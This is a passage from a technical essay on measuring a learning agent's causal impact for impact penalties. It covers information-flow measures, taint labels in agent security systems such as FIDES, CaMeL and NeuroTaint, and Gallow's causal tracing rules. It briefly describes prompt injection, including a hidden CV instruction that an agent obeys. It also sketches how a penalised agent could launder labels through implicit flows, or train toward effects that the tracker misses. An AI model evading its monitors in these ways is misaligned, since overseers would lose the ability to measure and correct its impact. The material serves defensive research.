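which compares the probability of the actual outcome given the actual action with its average probability over all actions. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which breaks a vase for certain, and the averaging treats them as equally likely. If the agent breaks the vase, the score is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. If it leaves the vase alone, the score is log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.42 bits. This is a clear improvement, because the agent now pays more for breaking the vase than for standing near it. The incentive to break the vase early remains, however. At 1 point per bit, leaving it alone for 100 steps costs about 42 points, while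 breaking it at once costs 2 points and then nothing, so the designer has to subtract the score for doing nothing.

But the score measures how unusual an outcome is, not how harmful. In a room so crowded that three of the robot's four possible actions break something, breaking something scores 0.42 bits and the one careful movement scores 2 bits. Penalising this score would therefore encourage a robot surrounded by fragile objects to break them.

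Local values have a sign, which energy transfers lack. Suppose a vase has a 50% chance of falling if the robot leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the robot steadies it. The robot steadies it, and the vase falls anyway. The average probability of a fall is 30%, so the score is log₂(0.1 / 0.3) = −1.6 bits. The score is negative because the robot made the fall less likely. The sign deals with the problem in Dowe's example of 50 units, in which an event that made a death less likely still counted towards the total.

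Seitzer and colleagues use a related term to choose which actions to explore. It compares the whole predicted distribution after an action with the average distribution over all actions:

D( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ average over a′ of p(s′ⱼ | s, a′) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This term is never negative, so it loses the sign, but it doesn't depend on luck in the outcome.

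*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) applies the same divergence to the agent's total future reward instead of an object's state. The paper averages over the agent's own policy, so a deterministic agent again scores zero. It also gives a version based on the ratio of the action's probability given the result to its probability beforehand. If the agent had a 0.25 probability of pushing the vase, and only a push could have broken it, then finding it broken raises the probability of a push to 1. The ratio is 4, so the score is 2 bits, as before.

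These measures still don't measure production. The denominator is a baseline, what would happen if the agent acted at random, so preempted backups cause problems, as they do for other baselines. If a loose shelf is about to fall on the vase, the vase ends up broken whatever the agent does. The broken vase therefore gives no information about whether the agent pushed it, and the score is zero. Using inaction as the baseline instead of random actions doesn't solve the shelf case, and it makes the score infinite whenever the agent brings about something that would have been impossible if it had done nothing.

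Measuring over shorter steps works better. If the measurement is taken immediately after the blow, while the shelf is still in the air, the vase is broken only if the agent pushed it, so the push gets its full score. Tracking information one short step at a time therefore comes close to tracking production in this case. It still fails if a backup cause would have broken the vase at the same moment.

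Ay and Polani prove that a positive information flow guarantees a path of arrows from cause to effect in the causal graph that avoids the imposed variables. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) derives a different definition, based on conditional mutual information, that also guarantees such paths. This resembles mechanistic continuity, but an arrow in a causal graph need not stand for a physical process. In the removed-safeguard case, the graph has an arrow from the foam mat to the vase because whether the vase breaks depends on whether the mat is there. If the cat knocks the vase off half the time, and it breaks only when the mat is missing, a random choice between taking the mat and leaving it passes 0.31 bits to the vase. The energy meter records nothing reaching the vase from the arm. Information flow therefore has an advantage for a designer who wants every broken vase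 to count, but only because it measures dependence rather than a physical process.

Information is also harder to add up than energy. Ay and Polani compare their method to putting dye in a river, except that flows of information, unlike flows of water, don't add up. Imposing a value on one variable can even increase the flow between two others. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a measure that requires no intervention and whose parts do add up along a chain, but the total still isn't conserved. An agent that emails a file to 1,000 people delivers the same bits 1,000 times and keeps its own copy, so Choi's audit, which compares the agent's losses with the world's gains, can't be used. On a computer, however, each copy is a separate operation that software can record as it happens.

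## Tagging what a software agent writes and following the tags

A program has no energy of its own to pass on. When a software agent deletes a file, the disk and the processor do the work, using electricity from the machine's supply, so in terms of energy every command is a trigger. The amount of energy released is also a poor guide to the harm. Copying a ten-gigabyte film that nobody wants takes far more work than deleting a file, which usually means removing its entry from an index and marking its space as free. Deletion takes about the same work whether the file is the only copy of a company's accounts or the fifth copy of a holiday photo.

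For an impact penalty, designers can instead use taint labels to track data that comes from the agent. A taint label is a tag that tracking software attaches to data from a chosen source and copies to whatever programs compute from that data. Security engineers use these labels to find where secrets leak and where untrusted input ends up.

### Labels as marks

A taint label is the closest thing in software to Salmon's mark. A single local act attaches it, and it remains at later stages of the process. But Salmon's mark has to persist without further interaction, whereas a taint label persists only because the tracking software copies it at every operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case that Salmon wanted to exclude, in which someone keeps a moving spot of light red by running along the wall with a red filter. If the runner stops, the colour disappears. Similarly,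 if labelled data enters a program that the tracker doesn't cover, the label is no longer copied, although the agent's influence continues.

A penalty based on labels needs four steps:

1. Attach a label, A, to everything the agent writes or sends. A deletion leaves no data to label, so the tracker puts a labelled marker where the file was.
2. Whenever a program combines two items x and y into a new item z, give z all the labels of both: L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y). Computer scientists call this a join.
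3. Record each step as an arrow in a graph whose nodes are files, processes and messages.
4. Charge for labelled items that reach protected places. If nᵢ items labelled A reach place i, and wᵢ is the weight of that place, then C = Σ wᵢnᵢ.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply a cautious version of the join to tools, the functions through which an agent reads and changes things outside itself. A tool's result and everything the tool may have written to receive the labels of the request and of everything the tool may have read. They also describe a label that lists everyone who may have contributed to an item. If Ann and Ben may have written one document, and Ben and Carla another, the label of a text that combines both documents lists all three people. An impact penalty needs the same kind of label, with the agent as one of the possible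 contributors.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of graph "execution provenance". They distinguish what influenced a result from what supports it, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A designer needs the arrows that show influence to compute a penalty. The designer can also use the graph to count the steps between the agent and a protected place, and apply no penalty beyond a chosen distance.

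### One changed line and two services

An agent that helps run an online shop raises the delivery fee from 4 to 5 in a shared configuration file. Two services read the file. The billing service adds the fee to each order, and that night it stores 40 invoices in a protected table. The reporting service opens the file only to look up a folder name, then writes 500 records to a protected archive. Every weight is 1.

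| What the tracker labels | Labelled invoices | Labelled records | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed line | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The whole file | 40 | 500 | 540 |

With labels on single lines, the graph has one route from the agent to a protected place, which goes through the line and the billing service to the invoices. The score would be the same if an employee had been about to make the same change an hour later, so a preempted backup doesn't reduce the penalty.

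The score would also be 40 if the agent had replaced the 4 with another 4. The label, like the chalk on the billiard ball, can reach the outcome without making any difference to it. Comparing the old and new values before attaching the label solves this simple case. It doesn't help if the agent changes a value that a service reads but never uses.

### When everything carries the label

Labelling the whole file multiplies the score by more than thirteen in one night. The next day, the archive feeds a sales forecast, the forecast feeds the orders for new stock, and each join passes the label on. Because joins only add labels, almost everything in the shop eventually carries label A, and the penalty saturates. Security researchers call this label explosion or label creep.

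A tracker that labels whole files treats everything the reporting service writes after opening the file as affected by the agent. Philosophers raised similar objections to marks. Elliott Sober pointed out that once someone has bolted a glass filter in place, a moving spot of light permanently has the property of occurring after that event. The spot therefore seems to transmit a mark, as the shadow of the Sydney Opera House did.

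Philip Kitcher added what he called derivative marks. If a passenger in a moving car holds up a flag, the car's shadow includes the shape of a flag from then on. The shadow doesn't pass that shape from one moment to the next, because the car blocks the sunlight anew at every moment. Salmon required a mark to come from a single local interaction, partly to exclude such cases, but the shadow meets the altered pattern of sunlight at one place.

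In the shop example, the shadow corresponds to a status page that displays the delivery fee and refreshes every second. Each refresh copies the labelled fee, so the page produces 86,400 labelled items a day, none of which produces the next. The graph is more useful here than the mark alone because it has an arrow from the configuration file to each refresh but none between refreshes. A designer can recognise this pattern and count the page only once in the penalty.

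Language models make label explosion much worse. In ordinary code, a tracker can check which variables an instruction uses, but in a language model any word may affect any later word. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. If the agent wrote one of fifty documents that a model summarises, the whole summary carries label A.

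For a single call to a model, this assumption is usually right. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in open-source code from 2,103 groups of related repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. But the errors build up when one call feeds the next. If each call independently had a 13% chance of making a label wrong, a label that had passed through ten calls would be right only about a quarter of the time.

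Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through networks of agents, without running any language models. Most experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label from then on. They compared several networks with an ideal one that had exactly the direct links each task needed. With five agents and four calls that introduced labels, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points. Densely connected networks did best, because messages passed through fewer intermediaries. Limiting the label-introducing tools to a few agents also helped. But labels still spread in the ideal network, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a safe way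 to remove them.

### Influence without copying

Labels can also miss real influence. Suppose the billing service contains these three lines:

```
hold = False
if delivery_fee > 4:
    hold = True
```

When the agent raises the fee to 5, the condition becomes true and the shop holds every order for manual review. The program sets `hold` to the constant `True`, which has no label, instead of copying the fee into it. A tracker that follows only copied data therefore misses the agent's influence. This is an implicit flow, in which the agent affects `hold` by changing which branch of the program runs.

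The usual remedy is a second label, attached to the program's current position and called the program-counter label. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, uses this rule. Inside a branch, the program-counter label includes the labels of the branch's condition, and every step in the branch adds it to its own labels. The variable `hold` then gets the right label:

L(hold) = L(True) ∪ L(delivery_fee) = {A}.

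Now suppose the fee was 5 and the agent lowers it to 4. The branch no longer runs, `hold` stays false, and the orders go out without a review. A tracker that only follows the steps the program executes finds nothing to label, because the agent affected the outcome by preventing a step. A checker that analyzes the code before it runs can label `hold` whichever way the condition turns out. Disabling a safeguard often involves preventing a step in this way, which is a problem for every measure of production.

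Following implicit flows makes label explosion worse. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) compared several ways of tracking data in real programs. The label creep ratio, which measures how far labels spread, was 45.4% lower for plain taint tracking than for tracking that included implicit flows. The study describes a hypothetical program with a command that runs text as code, where an attacker can control whether the command runs but not what text it receives. Tracking implicit flows would flag this command, and the study would count the warning as a false positive. If the command deletes something, an impact penalty should count the warning as a correct detection, because the penalty is about whether a deletion happens.

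The mark theory wrongly classifies shadows as causal processes and wrongly excludes sound waves. Label explosion resembles the first error, and a missed implicit flow resembles the second. Adjusting the tracker to reduce label explosion usually makes it miss more implicit flows, and vice versa.

### Labels inside language-model agents

Most current work on labels for language-model agents aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a fixed policy. For example, the policy may forbid a bank transfer if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

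A simple agent that reads one untrusted email would carry the untrusted label from then on, and the policy would block most of its later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable. The planner, which chooses the agent's next action, receives only the variable's name and can forward the email without reading it. If the planner needs information from the email, it queries a second language model that has no tools, and it can restrict the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no.

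Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the basic planner or FIDES. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each planner completed when not under attack.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
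|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows how much label explosion can reduce performance. FIDES recovers part of the loss in three of the four areas. The exception is travel, where the policy allowed many of the tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

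CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also keeps untrusted text away from the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both systems to a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one language model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider such code useful because standard methods can analyse how data and control flow through it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system then checks each tool call according to where its data came from. The paper objects that even restricted Python lets errors redirect a program while it runs, which is another implicit flow and makes strong guarantees difficult.

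FIDES deliberately leaves out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them all would in effect forbid an agent to write anything public once it had used a tool that might have read something confidential. This is a reasonable compromise for many programs, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control are interchangeable. This is the case in a language-model agent, since an email is both a text to read and a possible instruction.

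*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to detect both kinds of flow. It examines the log after a run and doesn't block anything. From the log, it builds a graph of tool calls, including notes that the agent saved in one session and used in another. For each sensitive action, it looks for traces of each untrusted source that could have reached that action. It checks first for exact matches, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning. If it finds no trace, it tests for an implicit flow by replacing the source with neutral text and asking a language model whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

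One of these methods uses a mark in almost exactly Salmon's sense. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text that a tool returns. If the code later appears in an outgoing email, it got there with the text, and no tracker had to copy it. But the code is lost if the model paraphrases the text.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 real flows, a recall of 0.935. It also raised 16 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.921. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The table gives the percentage of real flows that each system found, grouped by the kind of evidence that links the source to the action.

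| Evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inserted code | 15 | 100 | 60 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100 | 80 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2 | 47.1 |
| One passage of a long source | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| Influence on the decision alone | 40 | 92.5 | 42.5 |

The gap in F1 probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the flows that NeuroTaint targets. FIDES, however, is meant to block actions, and treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as suspicious. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had an F1 of 0.667. FIDES also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that tests only whether an action is unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

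NeuroTaint's test for implicit flows measures dependence, so it can miss a cause that has a preempted backup. If two web pages each tell the agent to send the same email, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to have had any influence. Xu and colleagues measured a closely related failure in language models. They inserted a piece of text that the output used, then added two more copies of it. They scored each method by how often it ranked the original text above an irrelevant passage, with 50% being chance. The copies lowered the score of a method that removes one passage at a time from 93–97% to 54–69%, depending on the model.

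Their own tool, Sightline, stayed at 99% or above. It uses attention, the operation by which a Transformer moves information from one position in a text to another. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. This form of mechanistic continuity lets Sightline trace the route the information took, even if another copy would have had the same effect. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so Sightline also learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use.

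### Following the agent's actions outward

FIDES, CaMeL and NeuroTaint track untrusted data into the agent's actions. An impact penalty must start from those actions and track their effects outward. None of these systems penalizes a learning agent for where its own writes go, and adapting them to do so would require several changes.

The tracker would have to cover the software that the agent affects. FIDES labels data that a tool writes, but it copies labels only within the agent's own planning loop and tools. If another company's billing service reads the configuration file, the label goes no further unless that service runs a compatible tracker. NeuroTaint's method of storing labels alongside an agent's saved notes could also work for files if the programs that read them preserve the labels. Much of the path outward from the agent usually runs through ordinary code, where the tracker can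 apply exact rules. The difficulties with language models return only when another model reads what the agent wrote.

A penalty also has to be an amount instead of a decision to allow or block, and it can be calculated after the agent has acted. NeuroTaint's audit comes too late to stop an attack, but a designer who calculates the reward at the end of a training episode could still use it. The audit adds an average of a quarter of a second per unit of execution.

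False alarms also affect a penalty differently from a security system. For a security system, an unnecessary block is usually better than a missed attack, but a penalty's effect depends on the difference between the scores of harmful and harmless actions. Suppose each alarm subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward, and error rates are the same as in Cai and colleagues' benchmark. With NeuroTaint, an action with a real flow would lose 0.94 points on average, and an action without one would lose 0.08. With FIDES, the averages would be 0.54 and 0.53, so the penalty would hardly affect the agent's choices.

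The largest change is in the agent's incentives. In prompt injection, the attacker is outside the system and the agent is the victim, but an agent that loses reward for labelled data has a reason to remove the labels. It could copy a file one bit at a time by branching on each bit and writing 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. This is an implicit flow, and a tracker that follows only copied data would leave the new file unlabelled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and keeping the labels, and the software that copies them, outside its control. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they reviewed report having records that would reveal tampering.

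With those changes, labels would handle three of the four software test cases. If the agent deletes a protected file, the labelled marker counts in full, even if a scheduled clean-up would have deleted the file a minute later. If the agent sends a one-line command that starts someone else's deletion script, the script's process inherits the command's label and passes it to the deletion. Labels have a clear advantage over energy here, because energy misses triggers. But if the agent stops files from being copied to a second disk and the first disk later fails, no labelled data reaches the lost file, so labels miss the agent's role in the loss.

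### Labels with amounts

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests addressing label explosion by replacing yes-or-no labels with amounts. A summary of fifty documents would then carry strong labels from the few that shaped it and weak labels from the rest. The paper also suggests measuring influence by intervention, citing Ay and Polani.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure the flow through a language model in bits. They take a stretch of the prompt and imagine adding small random changes, of variance τ, to the numbers that represent it inside the model. They then ask how much the model's next word would reveal about those changes. Their measure is

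½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where each λᵢ is the strength of the model's response to changes in one direction. If the model responds in only one direction and τλ is 3, the flow is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If it doesn't respond at all, the flow is zero. Štorek and colleagues prove that for very small changes the measure doesn't understate the true flow.

In the paper's main example, an agent screens job applicants. The employer's instructions require five years of experience. One applicant has only two, but their CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's instructions 27 and the remaining text 16. A yes-or-no label would treat all three sources the same. In an impact penalty, the designer could multiply a protected place's weight by the number of bits that reach it from the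 agent's text.

The measure works badly when the model is very confident in its output. Xu and colleagues show that the measure includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word it produced, so at p = 0.999 the factor is only 0.001. If the agent's message makes another model almost certain to approve a payment, the measure registers very little flow, much as an agent's predictable actions carry no mutual information. Such confidence is common. For one in five outputs, the open model Qwen3-8B gave all other words combined less than 1% of the probability. For the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked a real flow above a false one 63–75% of the time, compared with 91–96% for Sightline.

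FIDES uses amounts more simply. Its labels can record the form of an answer, so a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text counts as at most 1 bit, and the policy may allow that answer where it would block free text. This makes sense as a defense against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit instructions into a single bit. But an impact penalty shouldn't be smaller for a one-bit answer, since a single yes can lead the agent to shut down a server.

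Sightline keeps yes-or-no labels but removes those that are probably wrong. Users choose what share of real flows they are willing to miss. With a target of 1%, it removed 44–66% of the false labels, depending on the model. On AgentDojo, with a target of 5%, it removed half of the false labels, and a policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attacks.

These error rates hold only if new cases resemble the ones the designer used to set the threshold. A learning agent could break that condition, because if its reward depends on which labels Sightline removes, training will favour actions whose effects Sightline fails to detect. The share of missed flows could then rise well above 1%. Designers would have to keep checking the threshold against new examples from the agent.

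### When a person reads the output

Suppose the agent writes a report that recommends cancelling a supplier's contract. A manager reads it, agrees, and types the cancellation. The physical causal chain is unbroken, because light from the screen reaches the manager's eyes and the manager's fingers press the keys. But the typed words have no label, because no software copied one from the report to the text the manager typed.

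A designer could treat the manager like a language model and put label A on everything the manager types after opening the report. If the agent's reports go to the whole staff, everything the staff write would soon carry label A.

The designer could also compare the typed text with what the agent displayed, as NeuroTaint does with an agent's sources. That would probably catch a cancellation that repeats the report's wording. It would be less reliable if the manager used other words, and it would find nothing if the report only persuaded the manager to act a month earlier. The designer could ask the manager whether the report made a difference, but people don't always know what influenced them.

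The penalty can instead apply at the screen, which is the last point the tracker covers. *SPA* already checks each item that an agent wants to display, using the same rules as for data going into a tool. A penalty could treat the screen as a protected place with its own weight. If the weight is high, the agent loses reward for answering questions. If it is zero, an agent that would lose reward for changing the delivery fee can advise an employee to change it without losing any reward.

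## Tracing a chain of local effects through a model of the environment

When a manager reads an agent's report and then cancels a contract, no label passes from the screen to the keyboard. A model of the office can still connect the report to the cancellation if it has an equation for how the report affects what the manager types. Tracing effects through such equations requires only mechanistic continuity, an unbroken series of steps, and not a quantity that travels the whole way. The equations specify which steps are adjacent.

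### Structural equations

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly influence it. Suppose an agent deletes a file at 11 p.m. A scheduled job would have deleted the file at midnight, but it finds nothing to delete. Four variables describe the case, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the agent sends a delete command.
- D: the command removes the file.
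- J: the scheduled job removes the file.
- L: the file is gone by morning.

The equations are

L := D ∨ J, D := A, J := ¬A, with A = 1.

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The sign := means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. D and J are the *parents* of L.

L can depend on an earlier variable globally or locally. The test for *global dependence* on A sets A to 0 and recomputes everything downstream. D becomes 0, J becomes 1, and L is still 1, so the loss of the file doesn't globally depend on the agent. The test for *local dependence* on D uses only the equation for L, changing D to 0 and holding J at its actual value of 0. L becomes 0, so the loss locally depends on the agent's command having removed the file.

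### Gallow's rules

A chain of local dependence can connect two events even when the first didn't cause the second. Suppose a tornado approaches a farm, Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar, the tornado destroys the house, and she survives. Her survival depends on her being in the cellar, and she is there because of the tornado, but the tornado didn't cause her survival. Gallow (2022) uses this case in *How to Trace a Causal Process* to motivate rules for which chains count as causal.

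Each step in a trace pairs what happened with a contrast, such as "the file is gone, rather than present". The rules also need states to be ranked from most default to most deviant. A *default* state tends to persist if nothing disturbs it, and a *deviant* state is a departure from a default one. A step is deviant if its contrast is more default than what happened, and default otherwise.

- **Rule 0:** To test a variable, change its traced parents to their contrast values and leave its other inputs at their actual values. The variable can join the trace only if its equation now gives a different value.
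- **Rule 1:** Work outward in order, deciding about a variable's parents before the variable itself.
- **Rule 2:** A new step must follow from all the parents already in the trace, not just some of them.
- **Rule 3:** Include every deviant step that the other rules allow. Default steps are optional.
- **Rule 4:** After including a default step, include everything that follows from it until the branches rejoin in a single step.

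In the tornado case, the destruction of the house is deviant, so rule 3 puts it in the trace along with Aunt Em's being in the cellar. Rule 2 then requires changing both. Aunt Em still survives if she is outside the cellar and the house is intact, so the trace ends before reaching her survival.

Gallow calls a trace that contains only deviant steps a *productive process*, and one that contains every step, including default ones, a *dependence process*. A dependence process links two variables exactly when the second globally depends on the first. The rules therefore cover both relations that Hall distinguished, and a designer who wants to penalise only production can discard the dependence processes.

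The contrasts also solve a problem in Dowe's theory. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, describes a man who hails a taxi with his left hand because a dog has bitten his right. The bite explains why he used his left hand *rather than his right*, but the taxi would have stopped for either hand, so the trace from the bite ends there. Similarly, the chalk on a white billiard ball doesn't count as a cause of the black ball sinking, because the black ball's path into the pocket would be the same if the white ball were unchalked and moving at the same speed.

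### The backup and the switch

The table traces the deleted file, starting from the agent's command.

| Variable | Actual value | Contrast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the agent's command | 1 | 0 | Start here |
| D, the command removes the file | 1 | 0 | Deviant, so include it |
| J, the job removes the file | 0 | 1 | Default, so leave it out |
| L, the file is gone | 1 | 0 | Include it |

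The last row uses the local test, with D changed to 0 and J held at 0. The trace runs from A to D to L, so the agent caused the loss even though the file would have been gone by morning anyway. If the trace had included J, rule 2 would have required changing D to 0 and J to 1 together, so L would have stayed at 1 and the trace would have ended. The result therefore depends on allowing the trace to leave out the job's inactivity.

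The rules give a different result if the job deletes the file at the same moment as the agent. D and J are then both 1, and changing D alone makes no difference to L. Gallow allows a trace to start from several variables at once, as long as none is superfluous. A trace that starts from both the agent's command and the job's timer reaches the loss, so the agent is part of a cause. A penalty that traced only from one agent at a time would miss this case, and two agents could avoid the penalty by deleting files together.

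Now suppose that a file is due for deletion and the agent changes a setting that determines which of two servers will delete it. Let S be 1 for the first server and 0 for the second, and let D₁ and D₂ record which server removes the file:

L := D₁ ∨ D₂, D₁ := S, D₂ := ¬S, with S = 1.

These equations have the same form as those for the backup, and the corresponding variables have the same values. But neither setting is more default than the other, so the trace has to begin with a default step. Rule 4 then requires including both servers. Changing D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1 leaves L at 1, and the trace ends. This is correct, because the agent affected which server deleted the file but not whether the file survived.

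In reinforcement learning, however, a trace normally starts from an action, which is a departure from doing nothing. If the designer leaves out the setting and writes D₁ := A and D₂ := ¬A, the first step is deviant, the second server's inactivity is optional, and the rules attribute the loss to the agent. Including S as a separate variable between the action and the servers corrects this. The model therefore has to represent the settings an agent changes as well as its actions and their results.

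### Who ranks the states

Because the equations for the backup and the switch are the same, only the ranking of states distinguishes them. As a rough guide, Gallow suggests that a state is probably default if people would naturally describe it as nothing happening, or if it is what they imagine when they suppose an event away. Variables with more than two values need an ordering. For a chef, standing idle is more default than cooking a normal meal, which is more default than cooking a poisoned one.

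This guide doesn't always settle the ranking. The scheduled job runs every night, so a designer could reasonably treat running as its default. The job's failure to delete the file then becomes a deviant step, and rule 3 requires including it. As shown above, the trace ends before it reaches the loss. If the file has a weight of 1, the measured impact falls from 1 to 0 although nothing about the computer has changed.

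Published accounts of defaults allow both readings. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) mentions a version in which the default is how a system would evolve if undisturbed. An undisturbed computer would have run the job. The paper holds that the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, but that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) says that a modeller must justify the defaults as well as the variables and equations. Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* discusses people who share a causal model but disagree about causes. Some philosophers explain such disagreements by differences in what those people treat as default.

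The main critics of the ranking are Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), who propose in *Cause without Default* dropping it and looking for a fault in the model when the model gives the wrong answer. Gallow replies that one can build simple networks of neurons that the matching equations describe exactly, so the model has no fault. Under either approach, the designer of a penalty still has to make a judgment, about the ranking or about the model.

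In a learned environment, nobody has written the ranking down. It could be learned from frequencies, with each object's most common state as its default. But if an agent breaks the vase in most training episodes, a broken vase becomes the default, and the penalty for breaking it disappears. Another option is to train a model to predict each object's next state from that object's past alone, and to use the prediction as the default. This works for a vase, which stays whole if left alone, but works badly for the scheduled job, because the model would learn that the job runs at midnight. The safest option is probably to rank a few coarse states by hand, such as whole above broken and present above deleted, and to treat every automatic process as inactive by default.

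### When adding a variable changes the answer

The choice of variables matters as well as the ranking. Gallow (2018) first considers a simple definition of production, in which one variable produces another if they are connected by a path where every variable has a deviant value and locally depends on the one before. He then shows that this definition gives different results for different models of the same events.

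Suppose a monitoring program sends a "wait" signal every second, and a deletion script runs only when no signal arrives. The agent sends a command that stops the monitor. Let W record whether the signal arrives and K whether the script runs:

K := ¬W, W := ¬A, with A = 1.

Silence is a signal's default state, so W takes its default value, and the agent's command doesn't produce the script's run. But W only carries the command's effect to the script, so a designer could leave it out and write K := A. Every variable on this shorter path is deviant, so the command does produce the run. A penalty based on simple production would thus depend on whether the model includes the signal.

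Gallow responds by relaxing the definition. The first and last variables on a path must still be deviant, as must those where an important side route leaves or rejoins it, but the others can be default. The answer is then the same with or without W. The later tracing rules also yield the chain in both models.

By 2022, Gallow had decided that requiring complete independence from the choice of variables was too demanding. In one game, two players each have a switch, and money burns if the switches end up misaligned. The switches start misaligned. The first player flips, the second sees this and flips too, and the money burns, as it would have if neither had flipped. The first player's flip doesn't seem to be a cause. In a second game, each switch activates a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is active. The first player activates a bomb, so the second player, who would otherwise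 have activated the other, does nothing. The first player clearly caused the money to burn. Yet removing the variable for the second bomb turns the equations of the second game into those of the first.

This difference can arise under the tracing rules, but there is a partial guarantee. Adding an intermediate variable with one parent and one child can reveal new causes, but it never removes a cause that was already found. A model that omits such variables can therefore make a penalty too low but not too high. The guarantee doesn't cover the setting S in the switch case, because S has two children, and adding it removes a cause.

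Time steps cause a similar problem. If the model records whether the scheduled job *runs*, rather than whether it removes the file, then the job runs at midnight whatever the agent does. The trace reaches the file's absence at 11:01 p.m. but not its absence the next morning, because the job alone would have removed the file by then. As with the information measures, the remedy is to measure an object when it first changes.

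### Learning which objects interact

All the examples so far use equations that someone wrote by hand. In a learned environment, an algorithm has to discover which objects affect which. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for this. Object i interacts with object j during a step if removing i would change the probability of what happened to j:

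p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without i).

Here s is the state of all the objects, and s′ⱼ is object j's next state. The algorithm, null counterfactual interaction inference (NCII), trains a neural network to predict each object's next state when some of the other objects are missing. It then compares the log-probability of object j's actual next state with and without object i, and reports an interaction if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the network gives a hockey puck's actual movement a probability of 0.6 with the paddle present and 0.01 without it. The difference in natural logarithms is 4.1, so with a threshold of 1 the algorithm reports an interaction. If the second probability were 0.5, the difference would be 0.18, and the algorithm would report no interaction.

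The network has to learn what happens when objects are missing, but a robot's training data may never include a scene without the arm. Chuck and colleagues simulate absences in such environments by finding steps in which an object behaved just as expected from its own past, which suggests that nothing else affected it. The network can then learn from those steps as if some of the other objects had been absent.

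The tests of NCII used a synthetic environment, where variables influence each other by random linear rules, and four simulated physical ones: Spriteworld (shapes colliding on a flat surface), a robot arm pushing a block, robot air hockey, and a robot arm in a kitchen. In the physical environments, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of contacts. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on test sets in which half the cases were interactions, so guessing would give about 50%.

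| Environment | NCII | Best other method | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rules, 6 inputs | 25.1 | 27.3 | 35.4 |
| Spriteworld, 2 objects | 4.5 | 13.7 | 28.6 |
| Spriteworld, 6 objects | 7.4 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 14.3 | 39.8 |
| Block pushing | 5.1 | 6.2 | 43.7 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 21.8 |

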